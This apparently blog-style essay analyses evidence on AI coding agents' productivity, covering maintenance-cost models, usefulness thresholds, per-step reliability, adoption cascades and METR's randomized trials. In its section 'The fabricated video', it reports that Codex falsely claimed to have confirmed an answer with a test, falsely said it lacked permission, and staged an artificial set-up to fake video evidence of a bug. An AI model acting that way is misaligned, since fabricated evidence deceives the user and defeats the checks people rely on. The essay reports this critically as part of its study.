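Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, which Willison (2026) quoted in May 2026, gives a numerical example of how such delayed work adds up. The example assumes that each month of coding creates ten days of maintenance over the following year and five days in each year after that. Maintenance here means fixing bugs, cleaning up and updating the components the code depends on, but not adding features. The team hardly notices at first, because ten days a year is less than a day a month. But each month's code adds more maintenance, which takes about a third of the team's time after a year and more than half after 31 months.

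Now give the team a coding agent. If the agent multiplies the amount of code by *k*, and the cost of maintaining each piece by *c*, then a month of coding creates

*k* × *c*

times as much maintenance as before. An agent that doubles both therefore quadruples the maintenance. In Shore's model, a team that adopts such an agent in its third year loses the whole gain within five months, and then does worse than if it had never started. If the agent's code is as easy to maintain as the team's own, the gain lasts 19 months. To avoid the trap altogether, *k* × *c* must equal 1, so a team that writes twice as much code needs code that costs half as much to maintain. Giving up the agent doesn't help much, because the speed goes and the code stays.

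The mechanism is sound, but the numbers are illustrative. Shore asks readers to imagine what 50 developers might say about maintenance, and he concedes that the companies he advised were not quite as badly off as his graph suggests. His only support for the claim that agents raise maintenance costs is his reading of the news. His productivity line also doesn't count the additional software the team has built, which presumably has some value.

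The most important assumption is that people keep doing maintenance at the old speed. If an agent makes maintenance *m* times as fast, the condition becomes *k* × *c* / *m* = 1, and an agent that doubles the speed of both jobs meets it even if its code is no easier to maintain. Shore mentions this possibility at the end of his post, and his critics start from it. Applied cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly* accepts his individual claims but not the last step of his argument. In the discussion *An AI coding agent, used to write code*, keithnz, a programmer who works on decades-old projects, says AI has reduced their maintenance costs. Paul Dix, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a million lines of AI-written code that AI refined over a couple of months into reliable software that runs on millions of developers' machines. That project translated an existing program, so the new version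 could be checked against the old one.

A couple of months is too short to test Shore's argument, though. The companies he advised noticed the problem five to nine years in, and Claude Code is less than two years old.

Alex Ewerlöf, who uses these tools heavily and has built his own harness, is more worried about whether people understand the code. In *Coding is NOT solved* (2026), he argues that most of the cost of serious software lies in keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable, and that people who don't read a model's output have more confidence in it than those who do. He is happy to leave code unread in prototypes, personal tools and throwaway scripts. In a bank or a hospital, though, somebody has to answer for failures, and he thinks nobody can be responsible for something they don't understand. htmx's *code is cheap* argues that people who write code by hand learn it as they go,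 while people who generate it have to learn it all afterwards by reading, which is harder.

Luu's experience is the best reply to Ewerlöf. He used to work at Centaur, a processor design company where code was not reviewed by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock, most of them newly generated, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. So a team can make something reliable without reading every line. But Centaur employed about as many test engineers as designers, and Luu finds that today's models write poor tests unless someone who knows testing directs them. Centaur's designers had also written their code themselves, so when a test failed, somebody probably understood the broken part.

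### The fabricated video

In 2025 Luu asked Codex, running GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a change from outside the date range he had given, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and then a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the answer. He then asked for a video of the bug in the real development environment. Codex replied, falsely, that it lacked permission, and offered a video made in a separate test browser. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Something felt off, so Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial set-up to produce the failure.

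He called this a great experience, said he wasn't being ironic, and began using agents more and more.

Luu doesn't say that the search saved him time, or that Codex ever found the right change. He does describe saving time on data analysis, though the agents were hardly more trustworthy there. In one recent analysis, every part of the agent's work that he looked at and had not already corrected was wrong. He estimated that the analysis would have taken him two days by hand, or one to three hours if he steered an agent closely. Instead he let an agent run for a few days, looked in occasionally and corrected the parts he needed, which took about five minutes of his time.

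An honest reviewer judging the agent's output could give either episode a terrible report, because the work was false and, in the case of the video, came with fake evidence. Another honest reviewer, judging how much effort Luu needed to get what he wanted, could give the data analysis an excellent report, because he got an acceptable answer in five minutes.

The favourable report depends on Luu's ability to spot what is wrong. A colleague had an agent analyse how a system used its resources, and the agent concluded that a single task was using 514% of them. Anyone who passes on a result like that saves time only by leaving readers to check it. Fabricated evidence makes checking harder, since the video was supposed to be the check. When Luu simply asked agents to explain when a bug had appeared, about half of their explanations were wrong, but most of the wrong ones disappeared when he made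 the agents run code to test them.

### "Have you tried the latest model?"

People who report a bad experience are often told to try the newest model. Ptacek's six-month rule, which discounts failures more than six months old, was one version of this reply. People say much the same about the slowdown measured in 2025.

Ludicity conceded that scepticism could have been right six months earlier and wrong now, but he wanted a demonstration instead of a rule about whose experience counts. He asked his readers for a recent example, which was surprisingly hard to find. The example was "fine", even cool, but showed nothing near the gains that enthusiasts described. In spring 2026, a commenter on the forum Hacker News wrote that the complaints are as regular as the praise. About every six months, some people announce that the new models make all earlier criticism invalid, and others that the new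 models make the same stupid mistakes as the old ones. The commenter was defending an essay that somebody had dismissed as the work of people who only dabble, although its examples came mainly from the previous three months and several were from professional software engineers.

The reply to such reports is that each model is new, so a trial of the old one doesn't test it. There is some support for this. After the trouble in spring 2026, Anthropic gave two successive models the faulty change that had caused the forgetfulness, along with the surrounding code. Opus 4.6 missed the bug and Opus 4.7 found it. Anyone who concluded from the first result that Claude couldn't find such bugs would have been out of date one release later.

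But old failures can also persist. Luu asked models from the GPT-5.1 and 5.2 period to build a strong program for playing a board game, and every approach they suggested was bad. He later tried GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and then Fable, and all three failed in the same way without guidance. After 15 to 20 corrections, however, Fable could continue productively on its own, which the other two could not.

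An old trial becomes weaker evidence with time but does not become worthless. If each generation fixed half of the previous one's failures, a task that failed two generations ago would still have a one-in-four chance of failing on the newest model. Defenders of a new model are right to answer "try the latest one" when the complaint concerns a particular task that nobody has tried on it, but they can't then cite praise for older models, which is just as dated. Sceptics are right to reject that answer when the same task fails again on the new model, or when someone uses it to protect a general claim about programming that they also made about the last model.

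Sceptics can make their position just as hard to refute. In *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, Mastykarz (2026) grants that models are getting better at turning a clear specification into working code, but asks whether that was ever the whole problem. It's a fair question, because in a large organisation even adding a button can mean finding out who owns the service and which security rules apply. Others go further and say that coding was never the hard part. In *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, Rašić (2026) asks why, if so, companies paid programmers so well and put them through such difficult interviews. Someone who used to say that AI couldn't code and now says that coding never mattered has changed the standard for judging models, just as enthusiasts do.

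A better model would not resolve some complaints. One of Newport's readers, who had recently returned to a programming job after working as a manager, used Fable to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. Fable produced results immediately. The reader spent several days checking the code, asked for a few adjustments, and got it through a strict review by colleagues. A week later, in a meeting with the boss, the reader could barely explain how the fix worked, and decided to go back to coding by hand.

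## Why one programmer finds a model useful and another does not

Two programmers can give the same task to the same model, get equally good results and still disagree about whether using the model was worth the trouble. Much depends on how long each would have needed to do the task without it.

Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand. Using a model takes *A* minutes of the programmer's time, for instructing it and checking its work, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. After a failure, the programmer throws the result away and does the task by hand. The average time with the model is then

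*A* + (1 − *p*) × *H*

and the expected saving, compared with *H*, is

*pH* − *A*

So the model saves time when *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. This ratio is the usefulness threshold, the success rate above which a model saves a given person time on a given kind of task.

Suppose *A* is 30 minutes for a bug fix. A newcomer to the codebase would need 120 minutes to fix the bug by hand, mostly to find out where things are, so their threshold is 30/120, or 0.25. Someone who has worked on the code for years would need 40 minutes, so their threshold is 0.75. Suppose also that three successive generations of models succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time.

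| Generation | Chance of success | Newcomer saves | Expert saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −6 minutes | −22 minutes |
| Second | 0.5 | 30 minutes | −10 minutes |
| Third | 0.8 | 66 minutes | 2 minutes |

The newcomer will say that the second generation was the first one worth using, while the expert will say it was the third. Both are telling the truth about their own experience, and each can cite that experience against the other if they argue online.

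OpenAI researchers have used the same formula. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, most of them outside programming. A task took the professionals 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109, which puts the threshold at about 27%. GPT-4o produced work that graders preferred to the human version only 12.5% of the time, so a professional who tried it first would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. With o4-mini, at 29.1%, the figure was 1.02, and with GPT-5, at 39%, it was 1.12. (These are calculations from average times. Nobody timed people working this way.)

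Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. That takes *A*/*p* minutes on average, which is less than *H* exactly when *p* is greater than *A*/*H*, so the threshold is the same. But retrying increases both the time lost with a bad model and the time saved with a good one. Work with GPT-4o drops to 0.46 times normal speed, and work with GPT-5 rises to 1.39 times. In practice a second attempt should go better than the first, because the user can correct the instructions.

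### What the rule leaves out

The example's biggest simplification is that both programmers have the same *p*. Someone who knows the code can give better instructions and notice sooner when the model goes wrong, which raises *p* and lowers *A*. If the expert needed only 10 minutes to instruct and check the model, the expert's threshold would be 0.25 as well, and the two would agree about when the models became useful.

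In mid-2024 Luu sometimes ran a simple loop that compiled a model's code, ran the tests and prompted the model again until everything passed. He didn't find this useful for anything he knew how to do, but it let him put a little web game into a blog post without learning web development. By 2026, however, he thought models multiplied experts' output more than beginners'. Max Bittker, who runs a start-up that builds training environments for AI, told him this was partly because models are good at making counterfeits and experts can tell the difference.

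A newcomer who can't tell will count some failures as successes, and the rule charges nothing for that. Suppose a share *e* of attempts leaves behind an undetected error that later costs somebody *c* minutes. The expected saving is then

*pH* − *A* − *ec*

The 30 minutes that the second generation saves the newcomer are lost if one attempt in ten leaves an error that takes five hours to fix. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) makes the same calculation for an experiment in which business consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

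The rule also treats a failed attempt as worthless, though it may show the programmer where to look, or waste another hour by pointing to the wrong place. It also assumes that the programmer would have done the task anyway. Luu used agents to estimate how many users a bug affects for each support ticket it generates, and got a typical answer of 200. This took him about 15 minutes. He guesses it would otherwise have taken a couple of days, which he would never have spent. For a task like that, *H* should be the time the answer is worth to him. A programmer with many such questions may find a model very useful even if it doesn't help a colleague with a queue of ordinary bugs.

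### What moves the threshold

Familiarity with the code or the language mostly changes *H*. This partly explains why Karpathy, in October 2025, could use agents for Rust, which was fairly new to him, but dismissed them for nanochat, where *H* and *p* were both low. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's experiment were also working on projects they knew well. That slowdown was an average, though, and Lijo calculates that METR's data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

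Tests can both raise *p* and lower *A*. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents fail to notice their mistakes but often recover anyway, because error messages and other feedback catch what their reasoning missed. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are more likely to notice the error and stay stuck. Good tests give an agent more of this feedback and leave the programmer less to check by eye.

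Programmers also start from different standards. Luu looked into why some rave about the tests that models write while others call them worthless. He found that the admirers had done practically no testing before.

How much checking is sensible depends on how much time a missed error would waste. Lijo models checking as a search that takes some average time to find an error, if there is one. Suppose that average is 5 minutes, repairing an error before release takes 10, and a missed error wastes 600. Checking then saves time on average if the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the best checking time is about 16 minutes. For a hobby project where a missed error wastes only an hour, the same formula gives three and a half minutes. So a bank and a hobbyist can use the same model equally sensibly and have quite different values of *A*.

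Skipping the checks also lowers *A*, at least until the errors turn up. In the 600-minute example, someone who thinks the model is ten times as reliable as it is will seem to save about 12 minutes per task but actually lose 33.5, counting the time lost to missed errors. This makes enthusiastic reports hard to interpret, since the people who save the most time may be the ones who check least. In the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% had at some point accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Checking habits also change over time. One participant in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) had been checking facts much more carefully six months earlier, while another now spent more time wondering whether the code was correct, maintainable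 and secure.

The harness matters because it determines how much of the time spent on a task is the programmer's own. In the experiment in *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), people who completed a task correctly spent 25.1 minutes on it with GitHub Copilot and 12.5 with an agent, or 27.9 including the time the agent spent working. The agent would therefore save time only for programmers who do other work while it runs. In the sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), the median time for every 100 lines that went into the project was 5.5 minutes when human and agent wrote code together, 7.6 when the human wrote it alone, and 10.7 when the agent wrote nearly all of it. However, those people chose their own tasks and methods, and the recordings leave out any work they did before or after a session.

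A good set-up can make up for a weaker model. Dennis Snell told Luu that he had spent a day going through bug reports that Anthropic had produced with its restricted Mythos model and sent to Snell's employer, and that many of them were worthless. At the time, Luu was finding bugs with what was probably a weaker model and had no known false alarms, because he made agents check each report repeatedly.

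Skill also matters. Bittker's list of common mistakes, which Luu passes on, includes using an old model without realising it, doing everything in one very long chat, and wording a request so loosely that the model starts building something much harder. Luu thinks much of the skill is knowing how agents fail and working around it. AI companies try to fix these failures in each release, so a newcomer to agents may get results from the next model that an experienced user already got from the last one.

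Whether a model is worth using also depends on its price. In Luu's tests, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting cost an average of $24.21 per attempt to speed up one piece of code. If a programmer's time costs $60 an hour, that adds 24 minutes to *A*. In the first example, the newcomer's threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. The expert's would pass 1, so even a perfect model would cost the expert more than it saved. If an employer pays for unlimited use, neither programmer will notice this cost.

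Sometimes the organisation is the obstacle. Avdi Grimm, in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, compares the dispute to an older one about test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. Grimm worked that way every day while other programmers confidently said that nobody really did. A colleague suggested that in those programmers' organisations it may have been impossible to succeed with such methods, and that the same may now be true of agents. (The two of them are selling a course on coding agents.)

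Luu sees the same incredulity about AI and finds it reasonable, because so many of the positive claims are wrong or come from people with money at stake. But some of the disagreement is about how reliable a model has to be. A model that solves an open mathematical problem once in a hundred tries is a marvel, even if the other 99 tries produce gibberish, but a model that manages a decent code review that rarely is useless. By the break-even rule, if a problem would take a mathematician 2,000 hours, an attempt with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success is worth making as long as it takes less than 20 hours to set up and check.

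Whether a model is useful also depends on how many agents a programmer runs. Luu's agents used to break a clear standing instruction about once in 100 days of agent work. That was fine with ten agents and a human reviewing the results, but a thousand agents would produce ten violations a day.

### Small gains, sudden usefulness

In the first example, the success rate rose in equal steps. It can also shoot up, because an agent has to get many things right in a row. If a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *r* independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the result, then

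*p* = *r*ⁿ

A task of 20 steps succeeds 12% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. The newcomer, who needs a success rate of 25%, would start to save time when each step was 93.3% reliable, and the expert when each step was 98.6% reliable. Someone who tested only single steps would see a good model get slightly better, while someone who delegated whole tasks would see it go from mostly failing to mostly working.

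In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the task length at which the success rate drops to half. That length is about 14 steps when each step is 95% reliable, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times as long.

Real steps aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running total as the words came in, a task that requires no planning. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Newer models that reasoned before answering did not have that problem. An agent that can find and repair its mistakes will also do better than the formula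 predicts, which is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula only as a baseline.

Researchers still disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes over a long task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk might be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. In February 2026, Ord abandoned this idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another researcher's analysis indicated that the risk falls. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the kind of data behind that conclusion cannot establish it, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks have steps that are 99% reliable and the other half have steps that are 90% reliable, about 47% of attempts survive the first 20 steps, and 73% of those survive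 the next 20. The risk seems to fall because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the risk per step within each task is constant.

The mix of task lengths matters more to a programmer than the exact shape of the success curve. Someone who gives agents many tasks of similar length will see the success rate jump as models improve. If the tasks range from two steps to two hundred, the short ones will start working long before the long ones, and progress will feel more gradual.

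A smooth gain in speed can also feel like a jump because it can change how a programmer works. Fabian Giesen, whom Luu quotes, describes such "phase changes" in his own work. When an experiment takes a fraction of a second, he just tries things, but when it takes several minutes, he has to plan, take notes and switch to other work while he waits.

### A steady supply of converts

If 1,000 programmers have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the success rate of models rises by 0.1 with each generation, then each generation becomes useful to another 100 programmers. All 100 can truthfully say that the new model is the first useful one. Steady progress is enough to keep producing these converts at the same rate, so their continued appearance is no sign that progress is speeding up.

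A surge of converts is also hard to interpret. If the same 1,000 programmers have tasks of 20 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% wins over about 240 of them, and raising it from 95% to 99% wins over about 460 more. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but it removes four-fifths of the remaining errors, while the first removed half. Whether progress sped up depends on which measure is used. Many programmers also do similar work, so their thresholds may be close together, and an ordinary improvement could then win over many of them at once.

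Once programmers are convinced that models are useful, they may stop noticing progress. One programmer has suggested that each codebase has its own turning-point model, the first one reliable enough to be useful sometimes. At that programmer's workplace it was the October 2024 revision of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could dependably handle boilerplate. Later models made less of an impression, because there is little to gain from doing boilerplate better, and the team didn't trust any of them with core business logic, where a subtle mistake might damage data for years. Big one-off jobs have a similar effect. A team that needs to move to a new version of its web framework may try every new model on the job until one succeeds. Most of the remaining work is easier, so there is no comparable test for the next model.

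Raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.5 saves the newcomer 36 minutes per task, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 saves less than five. Even a perfect model would save the expert only 10 minutes out of 40, because *A* is still 30 minutes. Beyond that point, the expert will notice a better model only if it needs less instruction or checking.

### Why the reports come together

Many announcements came close together in the winter of 2025–26, whereas an even spread of thresholds would have produced them at a steady rate. The holidays, which make the change hard to date, also help to explain the cluster. Learning to use an agent takes hours before it saves any, and when thousands of people have the same two weeks free, many of them will discover its usefulness at nearly the same time. Someone who gave up on agents in the spring and tried again at Christmas would credit the model that was current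 then, even if one from August would have been good enough.

People also wait for each other. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many others have already made them. Unlike the usefulness threshold, a threshold in his model is the number or share of other people who must act before a given person will. In his example, 100 people are standing in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join if a single person is rioting, one needs two, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins triggers the next, until all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needed one, the first person riots alone, even though the crowd is almost the same.

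In another of his examples, the average threshold stays at 25 and only the spread around it widens. As it does, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six and then jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter warns that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

Programmers may be more willing to admit that AI writes most of their code once colleagues have done so. The first person in an office to say it may look like a promoter, or give a manager the idea that the company needs fewer developers. The twentieth risks much less. One front-end developer has described a department where nobody talked about using AI, though the style of the code suggested that everybody did. In such a department, one admission could prompt many others without any change in the AI models. This could happen even if nobody was willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold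 Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each simulated person a small chance of acting out of turn, and found that this could set off a cascade in such groups. This is theory, however, and applying it to programmers is a guess.

Some programmers argue that the main change in late 2025 was that it became acceptable to call models useful. They say models had been useful for writing lasting code for about two years, but anyone who said so was dismissed as a promoter until mainstream engineers agreed. One reports that by late 2024 or early 2025 they had several production applications with more than 90% of the code written by models. Woolf's complaint that he couldn't praise Opus 4.5 without sounding like a promoter suggests that the pressure not to praise models was real and still existed in February 2026.

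The objection is that the tools had changed too. A programmer who was building an AI coding start-up in early 2024 remembers that the models worked as a smarter autocomplete and struggled with anything nontrivial. Some converts had also been open about their views all along. Karpathy had both praised and criticised AI tools in public before he handed most of his coding to agents. A change in what programmers felt free to say can't easily explain his switch, or why Tornhill gave up writing code by hand without noticing.

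The people with production applications in 2024 and the person with the struggling start-up may both be right about their own work. An experienced developer who builds ordinary web applications and checks them carefully could have needed only a low success rate from a model in 2024. A start-up that has to make agents work for every customer, on whatever code the customer has, needs a much higher one.

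## Controlled experiments on programmers

A programmer who says that a model saved an hour knows roughly how long the job took with the model, but is guessing how long it would have taken without it. A randomized controlled trial replaces the guess with a measurement by choosing at random which people or tasks get the model. With enough people or tasks, differences in skill and difficulty tend to even out between the two groups, and the remaining difference is the effect of the model.

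### Trials of the first tools

Sida Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, published the best-known early trial in 2023. They had 95 freelance programmers write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave about half of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot. That group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) calls this a productivity increase of 55.8%, but 55.8% is the reduction in time, so the programmers with Copilot worked about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from a 21% to an 89% reduction. In 2024, Elise Paradis and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a more demanding assignment. They estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, again with a wide interval.

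Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers in their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, giving a random subset access to Copilot. Those with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. An earlier paper by the same team reported increases of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers got most of the benefit.

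A "task" in that experiment was a pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the result hard to interpret. A developer who splits one piece of work into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work. Lines of code have the same weakness, because a model can take 40 lines to do what a person would do in 20. The web-server trial avoided this problem by giving everyone the same job, but the job was very basic, and Copilot's training data probably contained many programs like it.

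The choice of measure is a problem for the whole field. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different indicators of productivity in the research on coding assistants, while a typical study used five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a single, simple answer for every setting. The literature review in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes most controlled experiments as positive, but says a few found no significant difference or a lot of time spent checking the AI's output.

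The tools tested in these trials are now outdated. The results are still evidence against the claim that no model before the current one was useful, because early Copilot seems to have helped many people, at least with routine work.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

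Each developer listed real work that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each item would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that item. (METR assigned 25 early tasks differently, which made no difference to the result.) Because the tasks were defined before the flip, nobody could make AI look good by cutting the work into smaller pieces afterwards. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, but they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't allowed, they couldn't use any generative AI, including code completion. The finished work went through the project's usual review, and the developers recorded how long they spent on it, including any changes the reviewers asked for.

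The quantity METR wanted was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. The developers did 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. The raw averages gave an *S* of +34%. But by the developers' own predictions, the AI tasks had turned out slightly harder, and after adjusting for that, METR arrived at +19%. In other words, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%, so the data only just exclude no effect at all.

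One of the models involved was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already won over the StrongDM team and the programmer who switched to Cursor in 2024. They may still have been right, since they were doing different work.

The slowdown is odd, because the developers could always leave the AI switched off. If they had used it only where it helped, being allowed to use it would not have slowed them down, so they must often have used it where it didn't. Some said they had used it more than usual because of the experiment, but those who reported normal use slowed down by a similar amount.

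Becker and colleagues went through 20 possible explanations and found support for five of them:

- the developers expected too much of AI
- they knew their projects very well, and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best
- the projects were large and complicated
- the models were unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions
- the models lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-time contributors have

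This part of the study is more speculative than the headline figure, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each to establish much. The researchers also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for the AI. The share of time with no visible activity also rose somewhat.

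Only 44% of the developers in the trial had used Cursor before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody got clearly faster over the first 30 to 50 hours with it. This is decent evidence that the developers didn't just need a week or two to get used to the tool, though the skill could still take hundreds of hours to learn.

The extra time may also have gone into useful work. Tasks done with AI produced 47% more lines of code per hour the developer had predicted. Those lines could be useful tests and documentation, or just padding. Developers who said their tasks had grown saw less slowdown than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the growth had caused the slowdown.

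The researchers did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general. They thought it might well speed up work on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and that better models could soon speed up even these experts. In their preliminary results, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to some of these projects without help, but tended to leave out tests and documentation or break the style rules.

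### What the developers believed

| Who | When | Estimated change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | Without taking part | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | Without taking part | −38% |
| The developers | Before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers | After the study | −20% |
| Measured result | | +19% |

The experts knew the design of the trial and stood to earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, but their forecasts were less accurate than the developers'. So the experience of using the tools was not the only source of the error. Hardly anyone seems to have expected a slowdown that spring. Doing the work barely changed the developers' estimates, which moved four percentage points closer to the result after a forecast that missed it by 43.

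The developers weren't bad at judging time in general. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, so they could tell a long job from a short one. What they got wrong was the difference that AI made. They never saw that difference, because nobody did the same task both ways. (METR itself relied on the developers' records of how long they had worked, but that is a much easier thing to report than how long the work would have taken otherwise.)

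The tool may also have made the work feel easier. Some developers said using AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. If an hour of reviewing code is less tiring than an hour of writing it, a programmer could reasonably prefer the slower method and easily mistake it for the faster one.

The developers' error casts more doubt on later claims of small speedups than on claims of large ones. On average, they thought that tasks needing 100 minutes without AI had taken them 80 minutes with it, when they had really taken 119, about 1.5 times as long as they believed. If everyone made an error of that size, a programmer who believed that AI made the work 1.5 times as fast would be gaining nothing, while one who believed in a tenfold speedup would still be working almost seven times as fast. Nobody knows whether the error does stay in proportion like this, and with agents it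 could be larger or smaller. Even so, a programmer's statement in late 2026 that AI makes them 20% faster should hardly count as evidence of any speedup.

The gap is an average over 16 people working on code they knew very well, so it doesn't show that every favourable report is wrong. Much of the best testimony also doesn't depend on estimates of time saved. Mollick said that Fable 5 built a map that no earlier model could build, and the Ladybird developer checked that his translated code produced the same output as the old code. But a sceptic who says that an agent wasted the whole afternoon is making the kind of estimate that the trial calls into question, although the average error in the trial was on the optimistic side.

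### How the follow-up broke down

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The method was the same, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
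|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

When METR's researchers published these numbers in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), they called them an unreliable signal of AI's effect on productivity, because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

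Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, because being assigned to do them by hand would be so painful. Another compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

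Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four. Doing all ten takes 20 hours without AI and 14.6 hours with it, a saving of 27%. But if the developer submits only the first six, the experiment will measure a saving of 5%. The coin flip can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits. The 5% is accurate for those six tasks but understates how much AI helps this developer overall.

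Likewise, if the developers who gain the most refuse to join, those who remain will gain less than the average. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It describes its data as very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

This reasoning assumes that developers could tell which tasks AI would help with more. The missing tasks are the ones on which they *expected* AI to help a lot, and in the first trial developers' expectations were wrong on average. A reanalysis of METR's published data provides some evidence that they could tell the tasks apart in this way. On tasks that developers had predicted would take at least an hour less with AI, AI cut the time by an estimated 12%, compared with 5% on the others and 6% overall. But the analyst had tried several ways of dividing the tasks,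 leaned towards ones that gave a large difference, and did not work out how uncertain the estimates were, so the pattern may be partly luck.

The reanalysis also looked for differences between developers, and in this part of the analysis it put the average time saving at 7% and the largest individual saving at 25%. To gauge the effect of missing data, the analyst then supposed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those at the high end of the data. On that assumption, the overall saving would be about 20%. This estimate is deliberately high, but the true saving could be higher. Using AI for a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI saves 90% of the time, and if developers keep all such tasks out of the experiment, the number of them can't be estimated from the remaining data.

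The pay cut makes it harder to say why people stayed away. For $150 an hour, a developer might put up with working by hand half of the time, and for $50 the same developer might not bother. From its interviews and surveys, METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but concedes that the lower rate probably contributed. So the refusals aren't a clean measure of how indispensable the tools had become. (A developer can also refuse to work without AI because it is more pleasant, even if it is no faster.)

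METR also reported problems it considered less serious. Some developers tended to leave a task unfinished if they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while the agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and the developer gives it 15 minutes of attention, the developer could record either 15 minutes or 60, and that choice could easily determine whether AI appeared to save time.

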